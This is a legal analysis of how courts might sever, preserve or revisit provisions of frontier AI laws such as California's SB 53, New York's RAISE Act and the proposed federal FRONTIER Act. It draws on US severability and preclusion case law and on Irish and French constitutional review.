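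The Ninth Circuit reversed her again on this point in March 2026 because it thought the order of events proved less than she had supposed. On 1 August 2022, legislators had placed a version without a cure period on the "suspense file", where committees hold bills while they consider the cost. Amendments on 11 August added a 45-day cure period, and amendments on 22 August extended it to 90 days. But the amendments also changed other important rules and exempted broadband services and physical products. NetChoice had not shown that the bill passed because of the cure period rather than one of the other changes.

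NetChoice also argued that without a cure period, an act meant to help companies comply would only punish them. The judges were not persuaded, because the Attorney General would still have to sue and, apparently, prove that a violation was at least negligent. California pointed to the act's stated aim of putting children's privacy and safety first, which the trial judge may have given too little weight. Neither side had fully developed its arguments, so the Ninth Circuit sent the question back without deciding it.

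For now, this uncertainty helps the state, because a challenger cannot get a preliminary injunction against the remaining provisions on severability grounds until it shows that they are probably inseverable. In *Sanchez* too, the court left the severability of Scope 3 emissions reports to the trial judge. Foley's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Challenge to California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Nguyen had raised that option at oral argument. A developer hoping to block all of SB 53 should therefore collect evidence from the legislative record before it files its first motion. Meanwhile, companies subject to the children's act have lost their 90 days because NetChoice won its claim against the assessments.

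### SB 53 without its publication duty

Suppose a court holds that California cannot make large developers publish their safety frameworks. The duties to write, follow and publish a framework are in one sentence, but the court could strike the words about publication and the rest would still make sense. The publication requirement should therefore pass the grammatical test with little difficulty.

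The result would be different if the court relied on the ruling about children's risk assessments and held that California could not require a developer to write a framework at all. A developer would then have nothing to implement or comply with, and the fine for breaking its framework would fail the functional test. The table is based on the narrower ruling, which strikes down only the requirement to publish the framework.

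| Provision of SB 53 | Can it work without publication of the framework? | Would the legislature have wanted it anyway? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident reports | Yes; developers send them to the state under a separate section | Almost certainly | Survives |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes; it covers warnings about danger as well as violations | Almost certainly | Survives |
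| Writing and following a framework, with fines for breaking it | Yes, but enforcement becomes harder | Disputed | Probably survives |
| Published summaries of risk assessments | Yes, if developers still make the assessments | Probably | Severable, but open to the same speech claim |
| Ban on misleading statements about a framework | Yes, when a developer chooses to discuss it | Probably | Survives |
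| CalCompute | Yes | Almost certainly | Survives |

The incident reporting requirement is the easiest to preserve, because an official can use the reports without reading the developer's framework. The provision on fines lists failures to publish and failures to report incidents in the same sentence, but a court can remove one and keep the rest.

Whistleblower protection is nearly as likely to survive. SB 53 protects certain employees who warn the authorities about a serious danger from catastrophic risk or about a violation of the law. If publication were voluntary, there would be fewer violations to report, but warnings about danger would matter as much as before, and perhaps more, because outsiders would know less about what the company had promised to do.

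The fine for violating one's own framework is the difficult case. A developer would point out that the law is officially titled the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The legislature chose public disclosure after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter safety bill in 2024. On this argument, the legislature meant to hold companies to promises that customers and researchers could read. A fine for violating a private document that the company wrote for itself is a different kind of law, and *Metromedia* suggests that a court should not create one by severance.

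California has the stronger argument under the volitional test. SB 53 defines a framework as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk, and the definition does not mention publication. Safety procedures can prevent an accident even if nobody outside the company reads them. The legislature also removed audits from the bill and passed it anyway, so it was evidently willing to accept less than some of its members wanted. That does not prove it would have given up publication, but it makes it hard to argue that lawmakers would have preferred no law to an incomplete one.

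The Attorney General would also have some ways to enforce an unpublished framework. The office can use its general investigative powers to demand documents, and a protected employee could reveal that the company had ignored its own rules. A greater difficulty is that the duty to publish and justify changes to a framework would probably fall with the duty to publish the framework itself. A developer could then privately weaken a rule just before breaking it, so the fine would deter little even though it remained in the law.

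A ruling that the term "catastrophic risk" is unconstitutionally vague would affect more of SB 53 than a ruling against its publication requirements. The framework and risk-summary duties, the ban on misleading statements about risk, one of the two grounds for protecting whistleblowers, and some incident-reporting duties all depend on that term. California could still require reports when stolen model weights or a loss of control over a model caused death or injury, because SB 53 describes those events without mentioning catastrophic risk.

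## What a severability clause does in a statute and in an agency rule

Legislators often add a severability clause, which states that the rest of the law should stand if a court holds part of it invalid. California, New York and Illinois all included one in their frontier AI laws. The clauses differ in what they cover, and courts do not always follow them.

### The clauses in frontier AI laws

Section 5 of California's *SB 53* makes every provision of the act severable. If a court holds a provision or one of its applications invalid, the other provisions and applications remain in force as long as they can operate without it. The reference to applications is useful because a rule can be invalid for some companies even when it has no separate wording about them that a court could remove. For example, SB 53 has no provision specifically about a Texas developer without Californian customers,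 but a court could rely on the clause to exempt that company and enforce the law against everyone else.

The clause in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) is narrower. It confines a ruling to the "clause, sentence, paragraph, subdivision, section, or part" directly at issue and does not mention applications. This hardly matters for the transparency report, because the plain facts and the summaries of risk assessments are in separate paragraphs, so a court could strike one and keep the other. The ban on misleading statements is harder to divide, because the same sentence covers a sales brochure and a chief executive's remarks in a political debate about AI. If the ban were valid only for the brochure, a court would have to sever an application. *Ayotte* suggests that it could, though the clause would not support doing so.

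The RAISE Act's final severability clause is in the amending act, where it has the same legal force as it would in the codified article. That article, in New York's General Business Law, has ten sections as the New York State Senate publishes it, none of them about severability. An early print from the New York State Assembly had a severability clause inside the article.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists "severability provisions" in its synopsis of SB 315. Illinois also has a general statute that makes the provisions and applications of acts passed since 1989 severable unless an act provides otherwise.

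California's training-data law, by contrast, has no severability clause. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) added one short title to the Civil Code, and the title's main section ends with a list of exempt systems, as FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, ends with its section on state laws, without the severability clause that often closes a bill.

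| Law | Severability clause | Does it cover applications? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, in section 5 of the act | Yes |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes, in the amending act but not in the codified article | It does not mention them |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes | Yes, at least under the general Illinois statute |
| AB 2013 (California) | None in the title it added to the Civil Code | No clause to apply |
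| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | None among its closing provisions | No clause to apply |

### How much weight a clause carries

In California, a severability clause creates a presumption in favor of severance, but courts still apply the state's three tests. SB 53's clause would add little under the functional test, because the clause protects only provisions that can operate without the invalid one.

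The clause is more useful under the volitional test, as direct evidence that legislators preferred part of the law to none of it. A challenger would answer that legislators did not write the clause with SB 53 in mind. Its wording is almost identical to the standard California clause reproduced in *Interesting Severability Clause* (Micheli, 2022). This weakens the evidence, although legislators who adopt standard wording presumably know what it does.

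Courts can infer very little from the absence of a severability clause. In *Alaska Airlines*, the Supreme Court said that when Congress includes no clause, its silence "is just that—silence", and California courts take a similar view. If xAI persuaded a court that one of AB 2013's twelve topics was too vague, California could still ask the court to keep the other eleven. Micheli notes that some people consider severability clauses unnecessary for this reason.

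Federal judges have sometimes given a clause great weight. In *Barr*, Justice Kavanaugh relied on one that Congress had enacted in 1934, 81 years before it added the debt-collection exception. In *Leavitt v. Jane L.* (1996), an appeals court had struck down Utah's limits on later abortions because its limits on earlier ones were invalid. The Supreme Court reversed without hearing argument. Utah's legislature had declared that it would have passed each provision even if others proved unconstitutional, and the Court thought the appeals court had no good reason to disbelieve it. SB 53's clause does not include a declaration like Utah's.

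### A detailed clause that failed

Texas wrote an unusually thorough severability clause into a 2013 abortion law. The clause made every word of the law and every application to every person severable, and it required courts to leave the valid applications in force even if the law was invalid in a large fraction of cases.

A Texas law required doctors who performed abortions to have admitting privileges at a hospital within 30 miles, and clinics to meet the standards for surgical centres. The trial court found that the two requirements together would cut the number of clinics in the state from more than 40 to seven or eight. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that both requirements were invalid on their face.

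Texas argued that the clause required a narrower remedy. Justice Stephen Breyer replied that courts try to honour a legislature's preference for a narrow remedy, but that the Court had never had to proceed "application by conceivable application" once a provision was invalid on its face. He thought that a legislature could otherwise protect an unconstitutional law from most facial challenges just by adding a clause. Judges would then have to do something closer to legislating, deciding which surgical-centre rules were acceptable for which clinics.

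Justice Alito, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the Court had overridden an explicit choice by the Texas legislature. The surgical-centre standards included rules on fire alarms and a rule that staff treat patients with respect, none of which could plausibly stop women from getting abortions. He wrote that federal courts have "no authority to carpet-bomb state laws" just because separating out the valid parts is too much trouble.

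Alito's objection has since gained support. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the federal constitutional right to abortion, he wrote for the majority that the Court's abortion cases had "flouted the ordinary rules on the severability of unconstitutional provisions". The Court did not have to decide a severability question in *Dobbs*, so that sentence is not a new rule, but a state defending a clause will quote it. Breyer's practical point is still good, at least when a court would have to invent the dividing lines itself.

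SB 53's severability clause is therefore most useful when a court can state in a sentence which applications of the law are invalid, such as those to companies with no connection to California. The clause would not save the duty to publish a framework if that duty were invalid for every large developer, because no valid application would remain.

### Inseverability clauses and fallback provisions

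Sometimes legislators would rather have no law than part of one, usually because the law is a bargain. They can then add an inseverability clause, which voids a set of named provisions if a court holds any one of them invalid. Micheli quotes one from a 2022 California housing bill that made it easier to build homes on commercial land but required builders to meet labour standards. The whole chapter would be void if a court held any of the labour standards invalid, except a rule on spending for workers' health care. The bill declared that rule severable, perhaps because legislators feared that federal benefits law would displace it.

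Courts usually enforce inseverability clauses. Alaska once planned to pay its residents a share of its oil income, with larger payments to those who had lived there longer. The Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) and saw no need to guess what the legislature would have wanted, because the law contained an inseverability clause. But in *Louk v. Cormier* (2005), West Virginia's highest court treated such a clause as only a presumption and kept the rest of a medical malpractice law after striking down part of it.

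One objection to inseverability clauses is that a legislature can use them to pressure judges. If a popular benefit depends on a legally doubtful provision, a judge who strikes down the provision also takes away the benefit. This objection is weaker when the benefit and the provision really were part of the same bargain.

A fallback provision replaces an invalid rule with another that the legislature has already chosen. A 1985 federal law let the Comptroller General, an official whom Congress could remove, decide how to cut spending if the deficit was too large. The Supreme Court held this invalid in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). Under the law's fallback provision, a congressional committee would instead propose the cuts, which would take effect only if Congress passed them as an ordinary law. The Court could apply the fallback without asking what Congress would have preferred.

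A frontier AI law could likewise require a developer to file its framework confidentially with a regulator if a court struck down the duty to publish it. That would solve the problem of enforcing a document that the Attorney General has never seen. But it would also strengthen the developer's challenge to the publication duty under strict scrutiny, because the statute would contain a less restrictive alternative. The state could answer that argument more easily if the law included findings on what publication adds to confidential filing.

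### If the federal duties fall but preemption survives

A frontier AI bill that trades federal duties for preemption is a bargain of this kind. Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and a court struck down the duty to publish a framework. The bill does not make preemption depend on that duty. If preemption survived, California could not enforce its own publication rule, and the public would have no right to see any developer's framework.

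If the federal disclosure duty were struck down but preemption remained, the effect on California would depend on why the duty failed. If the First Amendment stops Congress from requiring publication, it stops California too, so lifting preemption would not revive SB 53's rule. Preemption would still keep California from trying a milder rule, such as asking for the framework in confidence, because the U.S. House of Representatives bill covers disclosure to a state as well as to the public.

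The gap would be worse if the defect affected only the federal scheme, for example because its private verification organisations had too much power. Illinois might then have a valid audit law that it could not enforce, because *Murphy* and *Barr* leave it uncertain whether a court would also strike down the bar on state audits.

Congress could remove the doubt by linking each part of the preemption to the duty that justifies it. The bill could list the federal duties that correspond to each area of state law, and then provide:

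> Subsection (b) bars a State requirement only while the corresponding requirement of this Act is in force. If a court holds the corresponding requirement invalid, or forbids its enforcement against a developer, the State may enforce its own requirement against that developer starting 60 days after the ruling and for as long as the ruling is in effect. No State may impose a penalty for conduct before that date.

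This wording would bring state laws back quickly, but an injunction might protect only the company that sued, so Google could have to follow state rules while xAI followed federal ones. If an appeals court then reversed the injunction, Google would have to switch back. The 60 days would give companies time to prepare, but nobody would regulate that duty in the meantime. Congress could instead bring state laws back only after a final judgment, which would be more orderly but might leave a gap of several years.

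The clause would also change who wants to sue. A developer that defeated a federal audit requirement might face a stricter one in Illinois, so it might prefer to leave even an unconstitutional duty unchallenged. A state that disliked preemption would have an incentive to challenge that duty. The clause could also make the bill harder to pass, because members of Congress who would vote for it to get a single national rule could no longer be sure of getting one.

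A simpler clause would end all preemption if a court struck down any federal duty. This would fully protect the states' side of the bargain, but a small defect in the incident-reporting rules could then bring back every state audit and publication duty.

California and New York have already prepared for something similar. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, and it must withdraw that option if the federal rule no longer qualifies. New York's RAISE Act has the same arrangement, except that the state also receives copies of the federal reports. SB 53 also yields to federal law only "to the extent that it is preempted", so if preemption ended, California would not need to pass it again unless the legislature had repealed it by then.

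### When part of an agency rule is invalid

The FRONTIER Act would leave many details to regulations. Within 180 days the Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and issue rules for licensing verification organisations. If a court found part of such a rule unlawful, it could vacate (cancel) the whole rule, sever the unlawful part, or return the rule to the agency without cancelling it.

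*Regulatory Severability* (Caldera 2026) finds that courts are more reluctant to sever an agency rule than a statute. Most courts ask whether the agency would have adopted the rule without the invalid part, and whether the remainder could "function sensibly". They trace this test to *K Mart v. Cartier* (1988), which concerned a customs regulation on trademarked imports. Justice Anthony Kennedy upheld two parts of the regulation and struck down the third. He explained the severance in one sentence, writing that it would not impair "the function of the statute as a whole" and that nothing suggested the agency would have refused to adopt the rule without that part.

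Four dissenters formally joined that section of Kennedy's opinion, but they thought all three parts of the regulation were invalid. Caldera concludes that only Kennedy really endorsed the test. Lower courts then changed it, often by replacing "statute" with "[rule]". She thinks this change makes courts more likely to throw out a whole rule.

A 2001 case on broadcasters shows the difference. The Federal Communications Commission had given radio and television stations two ways to meet their equal-employment duties and had said that the two options were severable. The D.C. Circuit held one option unconstitutional and vacated both, because a rule with only one option would not give stations the flexibility that the commission wanted. Yet the remaining option could still have promoted equal employment, as Congress intended.

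Such statements are now common in federal rules, but courts sometimes disregard them. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit refused to sever a student-loan rule even though it contained one. The Supreme Court has offered little guidance. In *Department of Education v. Louisiana* (2024), it left an entire rule on sex discrimination in schools blocked, although the lower courts had found only three provisions probably unlawful. The rule's other provisions included protections for pregnant students. The majority said the government had not shown which other provisions were independent enough to take effect.

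### Caldera's argument from the Administrative Procedure Act

Caldera thinks courts should stop applying the severability test for statutes to agency rules and start with the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. Section 706 requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and the act defines agency action as "the whole or a part" of a rule. An early Senate draft included that definition only for judicial review. She infers that Congress wanted courts to examine a rule piece by piece and remove only what is unlawful.

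On her approach, a court would ask whether the remainder could pass review under section 706 by itself. It would no longer decide based on what the agency would have preferred. A court would still set aside some rules entirely, for example if the agency had never asked for public comment or if the remainder exceeded the agency's powers.

The text clearly allows a court to set aside part of a rule, but it is less clear that it requires this, and Caldera accepts that the APA contains no explicit command to sever. An older case is also a problem for her argument. In *Federal Power Commission v. Idaho Power* (1952), a similar statute let courts set aside an order "in whole or in part". An appeals court had removed a condition from a power company's licence and left the licence in force. The Supreme Court reversed, because the commission might have preferred to refuse the licence altogether. Caldera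 uses the case to show that whether to sever depends on the statute under which a court reviews the agency, but the Court there left that decision to the agency.

*Idaho Power* would matter a great deal to an AI licensing agency. Suppose the agency let a company release a model on condition that it monitored users for attempts to make weapons, and a court held the condition unlawful. If the court severed the condition, the company could release a model that the agency had never judged safe without monitoring. Even Caldera's test would probably prevent severance here, since no evidence would support an approval without the condition. Returning the whole decision to the agency would be safer.

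The FRONTIER Act would require the department's framework rule to address every item on a list that includes risk thresholds, cybersecurity and incident response. If a court struck down the part on cybersecurity, the rest of the rule would no longer cover everything the Act requires, and a developer could argue that the whole rule must fall. A court applying Caldera's approach might instead keep the valid parts and order the department to fill the gap, because section 706 also lets courts compel an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld.

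An agency can prepare for these disputes by explaining in the rule which parts work independently and why, and asking for public comment on that explanation. Such an explanation is more persuasive than a one-line severability statement because courts generally judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when it adopted it. An agency might also include an inseverability clause if it would rather have no rule than only part of one. Caldera thinks such a clause might be allowed as a fallback the agency chose in advance, although this is in tension with her view that Congress told courts to sever.

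Her argument applies only to federal agencies. New York's courts would decide under state law what remained of a RAISE Act regulation.

### Challenges to old rules after *Corner Post*

A federal rule can now face a challenge long after the agency adopts it. Plaintiffs generally have six years to sue the federal government under the APA, and most courts used to count from the date of the rule. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 rule on the fees shops pay on debit card purchases. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the six years begin only when the rule injures the plaintiff, so the truck stop had sued in time.

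If the Commerce Department adopted a framework rule in 2027, a company that first became large enough to be covered in 2036 could challenge the rule until 2042. The department would then have to defend choices that officials made years earlier about much weaker models. Its explanation of which parts could work separately might also be out of date, especially if the department had since added requirements that relied on the original ones.

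Caldera argues that stronger severability rules are a fair counterpart to *Corner Post* and *Loper Bright*, since both decisions make it easier to defeat a rule. That is a reasonable policy argument, but it is not evidence of what Congress meant in 1946. Congress could deal with late challenges more directly by setting a shorter deadline in the AI statute itself, as it has done for many environmental rules. A deadline of 60 days from publication would give the department early certainty. But a company founded after the deadline could never bring an ordinary challenge, so Congress would have to decide whether the company could still contest the rule's validity if the government tried to fine it.

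## Whether a ruling that upholds the whole law protects its individual provisions

If a court rejects a developer's challenge to SB 53, California will say the court upheld the law. How much this helps the state in the next case depends on what the court decided. The judge may have only refused to block the law before trial, or given final judgment against a facial challenge. In some countries, a court can approve a bill before it becomes law.

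| Kind of approval | Whom it binds | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a preliminary injunction | Nobody at trial, except on points of law that an appeals court has settled | The claims in that request | Until final judgment |
| Final American ruling against a facial challenge | The parties, and lower courts if an appeals court published the ruling | The provisions and objections the court decided | Until a higher court overrules it or the facts change |
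| Irish Supreme Court's approval of a bill | Every Irish court | The whole bill, or the provisions the President referred | As long as the provision remains law |
| French Constitutional Council's approval | Every French court and public authority | Provisions approved in both the reasons and the ruling | Until circumstances change |
| A legislature's own approval | No court | The whole law | Until the legislature changes its mind |

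### Approval before trial and approval by politicians

Judge Bernal refused to block California's training-data law, AB 2013, but xAI can still ask him to strike it down after a trial. In *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), the Supreme Court said that findings made at the preliminary stage do not bind the court later.

xAI's appeal could do more lasting damage to its case. The Ninth Circuit generally treats its published conclusions on pure points of law as binding, even in an appeal about early relief. If it holds that training-data summaries are commercial speech, that holding will govern xAI's trial and bind other federal trial judges in California. If it holds only that xAI offered too little evidence of a valuable secret, xAI can come back with more.

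A legislature's approval of a statute does not bind the courts. They presume that the statute is valid and may respect the legislature's factual findings, but they decide the constitutional question themselves. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto even though Congress had put 295 such vetoes into 196 statutes over half a century and presidents had signed most of those statutes.

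Governments also check bills privately. Irish bills apparently do not reach parliament unless the Attorney General considers them constitutional (Hogan, 2023, *The History and Use of Article 26*). This may keep out some unconstitutional bills, but the advice is confidential, and a company that later challenges the law can ask a court to disagree with the Attorney General.

### Precedent and claim preclusion

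A final judgment for the state can affect later cases through precedent. Lower courts must follow a higher court's legal reasoning, so a published Ninth Circuit opinion upholding SB 53's framework duty would count even against developers that took no part in the case. But a precedent covers only the questions the court decided, so a ruling on free speech would not settle whether the same duty is too vague.

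Claim preclusion stops a party from suing twice on the same claim. *Identity Crisis* (Keenan, 2017) lists three conditions: both sides were parties to the earlier case, it ended in a valid final judgment, and the claim is the same. Preclusion also bars arguments that the plaintiff should have raised in the first case. If Google lost a free-speech challenge to the framework duty, it could not sue again the next year on vagueness grounds, but xAI could if it had taken no part in Google's case.

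Keenan points out that preclusion often matters little in constitutional cases, because a new plaintiff can bring whatever claim the first one lost. But a new plaintiff may be very hard to find when a statute applies to only a few companies, as frontier AI laws do. If the five largest developers sued California together and lost, there might be nobody left with both a reason and a right to sue. A developer that isn't a party but directs and pays for a trade association's suit may also be bound by the result, under exceptions the Supreme Court described in *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008).

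A related rule, issue preclusion, stops a party from reopening a question that an earlier court actually decided and had to decide to reach its judgment. If Google lost its own suit, ignored the duty and then faced a penalty, it probably could not repeat the failed argument, even as the defendant.

### From *McConnell* to *Citizens United*

Section 203 of the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 barred corporations and unions from using their general funds for broadcast advertisements that named a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. The Supreme Court ruled on this restriction four times in seven years. In *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), it upheld section 203 on its face by five votes to four. The majority thought that most of these advertisements were meant to influence votes, even those presented as discussions of an issue.

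In 2004 Wisconsin Right to Life, an anti-abortion group, wanted to broadcast advertisements asking people to tell their two senators to oppose filibusters of judicial nominees. One of the senators, Russ Feingold, was running for re-election. The trial court refused a preliminary injunction because it thought *McConnell* left no room for an as-applied challenge, according to the official summary on FindLaw. The group did not run the advertisements, and the court dismissed the case. The U.S. Supreme Court (2006) set the dismissal aside. It wrote that in upholding section 203 on its face, "we did not purport to resolve future as-applied challenges".

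The group won the following year, again by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts's controlling opinion allowed the government to ban an advertisement only if it could not reasonably be read as anything but an appeal to vote for or against a candidate. Section 203 remained in force against advertisements of that kind.

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), a non-profit corporation wanted to offer a hostile film about Hillary Clinton on cable television during the 2008 primaries. It had dropped its facial challenge in the trial court, but the Supreme Court considered it anyway, overruled this part of *McConnell* and struck down the restriction on its face. The vote was again five to four. The result owed more to a change of judges than to new facts. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who had co-written the *McConnell* opinion, had retired, and Justice Alito had replaced her.

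The act also requires the sponsors of these advertisements to identify themselves and report their spending. *McConnell* had upheld these disclosure rules on their face but had allowed for a later challenge by a group that could show its donors would suffer threats or reprisals. Citizens United had no such evidence, and the Court upheld the rules as applied to it by eight votes to one.

A final ruling that SB 53's publication duty is valid on its face would probably still allow a similar challenge. A developer might show that publishing its safety thresholds would help attackers even with the redactions the statute allows. But it could not easily argue again that the duty compels an opinion, because the first court would already have rejected that objection for every large developer.

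### Suing twice over the same law

Texas abortion clinics sued twice over a 2013 state law on admitting privileges and surgical-centre standards. In the first case, filed before the law took effect, they challenged the admitting-privileges rule on its face. The Fifth Circuit upheld the rule and noted that the major Texas cities would still have several clinics each. A week later, many of the same plaintiffs sued again. By then the rule was in force and about half of the state's 40 or so clinics had closed. This time they challenged the rule only as it applied to clinics in McAllen and El Paso, and they added a challenge to the surgical-centre standards.

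The Fifth Circuit allowed the claim about the two clinics but held that claim preclusion barred the rest. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the Supreme Court held that claim preclusion barred none of the claims. Justice Breyer's opinion (reproduced by FindLaw) gives the example of prisoners who sue over contaminated water and lose because the judge doubts that it will do serious harm. If prisoners later start dying, it would make no sense to stop the others from suing again. The clinics could likewise sue again because their second case relied on actual closures rather than predictions.

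The challenge to the surgical-centre standards was a separate claim because the standards served a different purpose and took effect on a different date. Breyer reasoned that plaintiffs who had to challenge every provision of a statute at once or lose the chance would put every conceivable objection into their first complaint. Texas had also not yet written its surgical-centre rules when the clinics first sued. The clinics could reasonably have hoped for exemptions, since Texas had excused 336 of its 433 surgical centres from at least some of the requirements.

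The Court also held that the trial judge could block the admitting-privileges rule throughout Texas, although the clinics had sought relief for only two places. An as-applied suit can therefore end in a facial ruling if the evidence supports one. After *Trump v. CASA*, though, a federal injunction would usually protect only the plaintiffs.

Dissenting in *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt*, Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, thought that challenges to provisions placing the same kind of burden on the same right belonged in one case. In a separate dissent, Justice Thomas called the outcome "an abortion exception to ordinary rules of res judicata", the traditional name for preclusion. The *Dobbs* majority later made the same complaint.

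The holding on new facts still looks secure. In *Lucky Brand v. Marcel Fashions* (2020), a trademark case, a unanimous Court cited *Hellerstedt* for the general rule that preclusion does not bar claims based on events after the first complaint. The holding on separate provisions is less secure. Under Keenan's narrow reading, a plaintiff would still have to challenge provisions together if they impose interlocking requirements, serve similar functions and take effect at about the same time.

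SB 53's duties to publish a framework and summaries of the risk assessments made under it meet all of those conditions, so a developer that objects to both should challenge both in its first suit. Incident reporting has a different function, so a developer could more safely challenge it later. If an early challenge to the Illinois audit would have been unripe, a developer is very unlikely to lose that claim by waiting.

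### When the facts behind a law change

A law can become invalid when the facts that justified it change, even if its text and the constitutional test stay the same. *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938) concerned a federal ban on interstate shipments of filled milk, which has vegetable oil in place of butterfat. Congress had heard evidence that filled milk was less nutritious than ordinary milk and that sellers could pass it off as ordinary milk. The Supreme Court upheld the ban but added that a challenger could later attack such a law by showing that the facts behind it "have ceased to exist".

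The same company, by then called Milnot, did this 34 years later. In *Milnot v. Richardson* (1972), a federal trial court in Illinois found that other companies were legally selling very similar imitation dairy products across state lines, and held that there was no longer a rational reason to ban Milnot's product. Such rulings are rare because the rational-basis test heavily favours the government.

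*Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) is the best-known modern example. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties to get federal approval before changing their election rules. A formula determined which ones were covered, based on whether they had used devices such as literacy tests and had low voter registration or turnout in the 1960s or early 1970s. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme in 1966 and again after later renewals. In 2006 Congress renewed it for another 25 years without updating the formula.

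The Court struck down the formula, five to four, because it no longer reflected current conditions. In Mississippi, for example, registration among Black residents had risen from under 7 percent in the mid-1960s to 76 percent in 2004, slightly above the white rate. The dissenters answered that the approval requirement had produced much of this progress and that Congress had collected ample evidence of continuing discrimination. The majority left the approval requirement in the statute, but without a formula the requirement applies to almost no state or local government.

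A developer could not simply apply *Shelby County* to an AI law, because the decision rests partly on the equal status of the states. It is still a warning to any legislature that keeps renewing an old formula. A trial judge may find that the facts behind an earlier Supreme Court decision no longer hold, but must still apply its legal test, which only the Supreme Court can replace.

### A compute threshold that stops tracking risk

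Suppose a large developer challenges the Illinois audit requirement in 2028 and argues that the threshold of 10^26 computing operations is arbitrary. The court hears evidence that models above the threshold do much better than smaller ones on tests of hacking and weapons knowledge. It finds the threshold reasonable and upholds the requirement.

Suppose, for illustration, that better training methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year. After five years, a developer could match a model at the 2028 threshold with 1/32 of the computing, about 3 × 10^24 operations, and would owe no audit for that model. Another company with enough revenue might inefficiently train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It would have to pay for an audit every year even if the model showed no dangerous ability on any test.

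The second company could sue in 2033. If an appeals court had endorsed the 2028 decision, that decision might settle which constitutional test applies, but it could not establish that the threshold still corresponded to risk. Under *Hellerstedt*, even the developer that lost in 2028 could sue again. The company with the smaller model would have no reason to challenge the threshold, so only the legislature could extend the law to cover it.

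Illinois would probably still win under rational-basis review. It could argue that new dangers tend to appear first in the largest models, that computing power is easy to measure before release, and that a legislature may deal with a problem in stages. To win, the company would have to prove, much as Milnot did, that the line no longer had any sensible connection to its purpose.

The duty to publish the audit report is more vulnerable than the private inspection because it compels speech. Under intermediate scrutiny, Illinois would need evidence that publication by *these* companies still served the public, and studies from 2028 might not be enough. The publication duty could therefore be struck down while the private inspection remained in force, even though the court had upheld both in 2028.

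SB 53 may itself produce the evidence a challenger needs. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. If the department reported three years in a row that the definition's threshold covered the wrong models, and the legislature did nothing, a challenger could use those reports against the state.

### Ireland: permanent approval of a bill

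American federal courts cannot approve a bill in advance, because they may decide only real disputes. Massachusetts and a few other states allow lawmakers to ask their highest court for an opinion, but it is usually only advice. In Ireland, once parliament has passed a bill, the President may refer it to the Supreme Court under Article 26 of the constitution, after consulting an advisory body called the Council of State. The Court has 60 days to decide, and its decision is final. If it approves the bill, Article 34.3.3 forbids any court to question the law's constitutionality again. This protection covers the whole law if the President referred the whole bill, and otherwise only the provisions referred.

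In return, the state risks losing the entire bill if the Court finds one provision invalid, because severance is not available under Article 26. The Employment Equality Bill of 1996 had 74 sections and amended or referred to 33 other statutes, but all of it failed because the Court objected to a few sections, including one that required employers to pay for adaptations for disabled workers. A frontier AI bill that combined a sound reporting duty with a constitutionally doubtful audit requirement would face the same risk.

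Hogan explains that the immunity was not in the original constitution of 1937. Parliament added it in 1941 because it feared that people would treat the Court's decisions as mere advice. In 1967 a committee proposed allowing challenges after seven years, and in 1996 a review group wanted to abolish the immunity, but neither change happened.

The Court hears no evidence in these cases. Lawyers it appoints argue against the bill by imagining situations in which it might work unfairly. They may raise cases that would never occur and may miss a real one. The Journal (2023) notes that the immunity remains even if the law proves more unfair in practice than anyone expected when the Court approved it.

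This makes presidents cautious about referring bills. In April 2026 Catherine Connolly signed a major asylum bill without referring it, despite having concerns about it. Her office said she had to consider a future litigant's ability to sue "on the basis of facts rather than abstract grounds", according to The Irish Times' *Catherine Connolly signs International Protection Bill into law* (2026). Her predecessor, Michael D. Higgins, referred only one bill in 14 years, as The Irish Times' *What is the Council of State and why is it meeting today* (2026) reports.

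If the Irish Supreme Court had approved the compute threshold in the example above, neither company could argue in 2033 that the threshold had become unconstitutional. A company could still object that an official had used powers under the law unfairly in its own case. It could also rely on European Union law, which the Irish immunity does not override. The Irish Statute Book's *Constitution of Ireland* also protects measures "necessitated by the obligations of membership" of the European Union. An Irish provision that did no more than the EU AI Act requires would therefore be largely protected without Article 26.

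### France: approval of what the court examined

In France, the Constitutional Council can review a law before the President signs it, usually at the request of at least 60 members of either house of parliament. If it rejects a provision that is separable from the rest, the President can sign the law without that provision. Since 2010, the parties to an ordinary lawsuit have also been able to challenge laws already in force by asking the courts to send a question to the Council.

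The courts cannot normally refer a provision to the Council if the Council has already approved it in both the reasons and the formal ruling of an earlier decision. But the Council has sometimes declared a whole law constitutional after discussing only the articles that legislators attacked. If it upheld a whole French AI law after examining the audit requirement but not the incident-reporting duty, a developer could challenge the reporting duty immediately.

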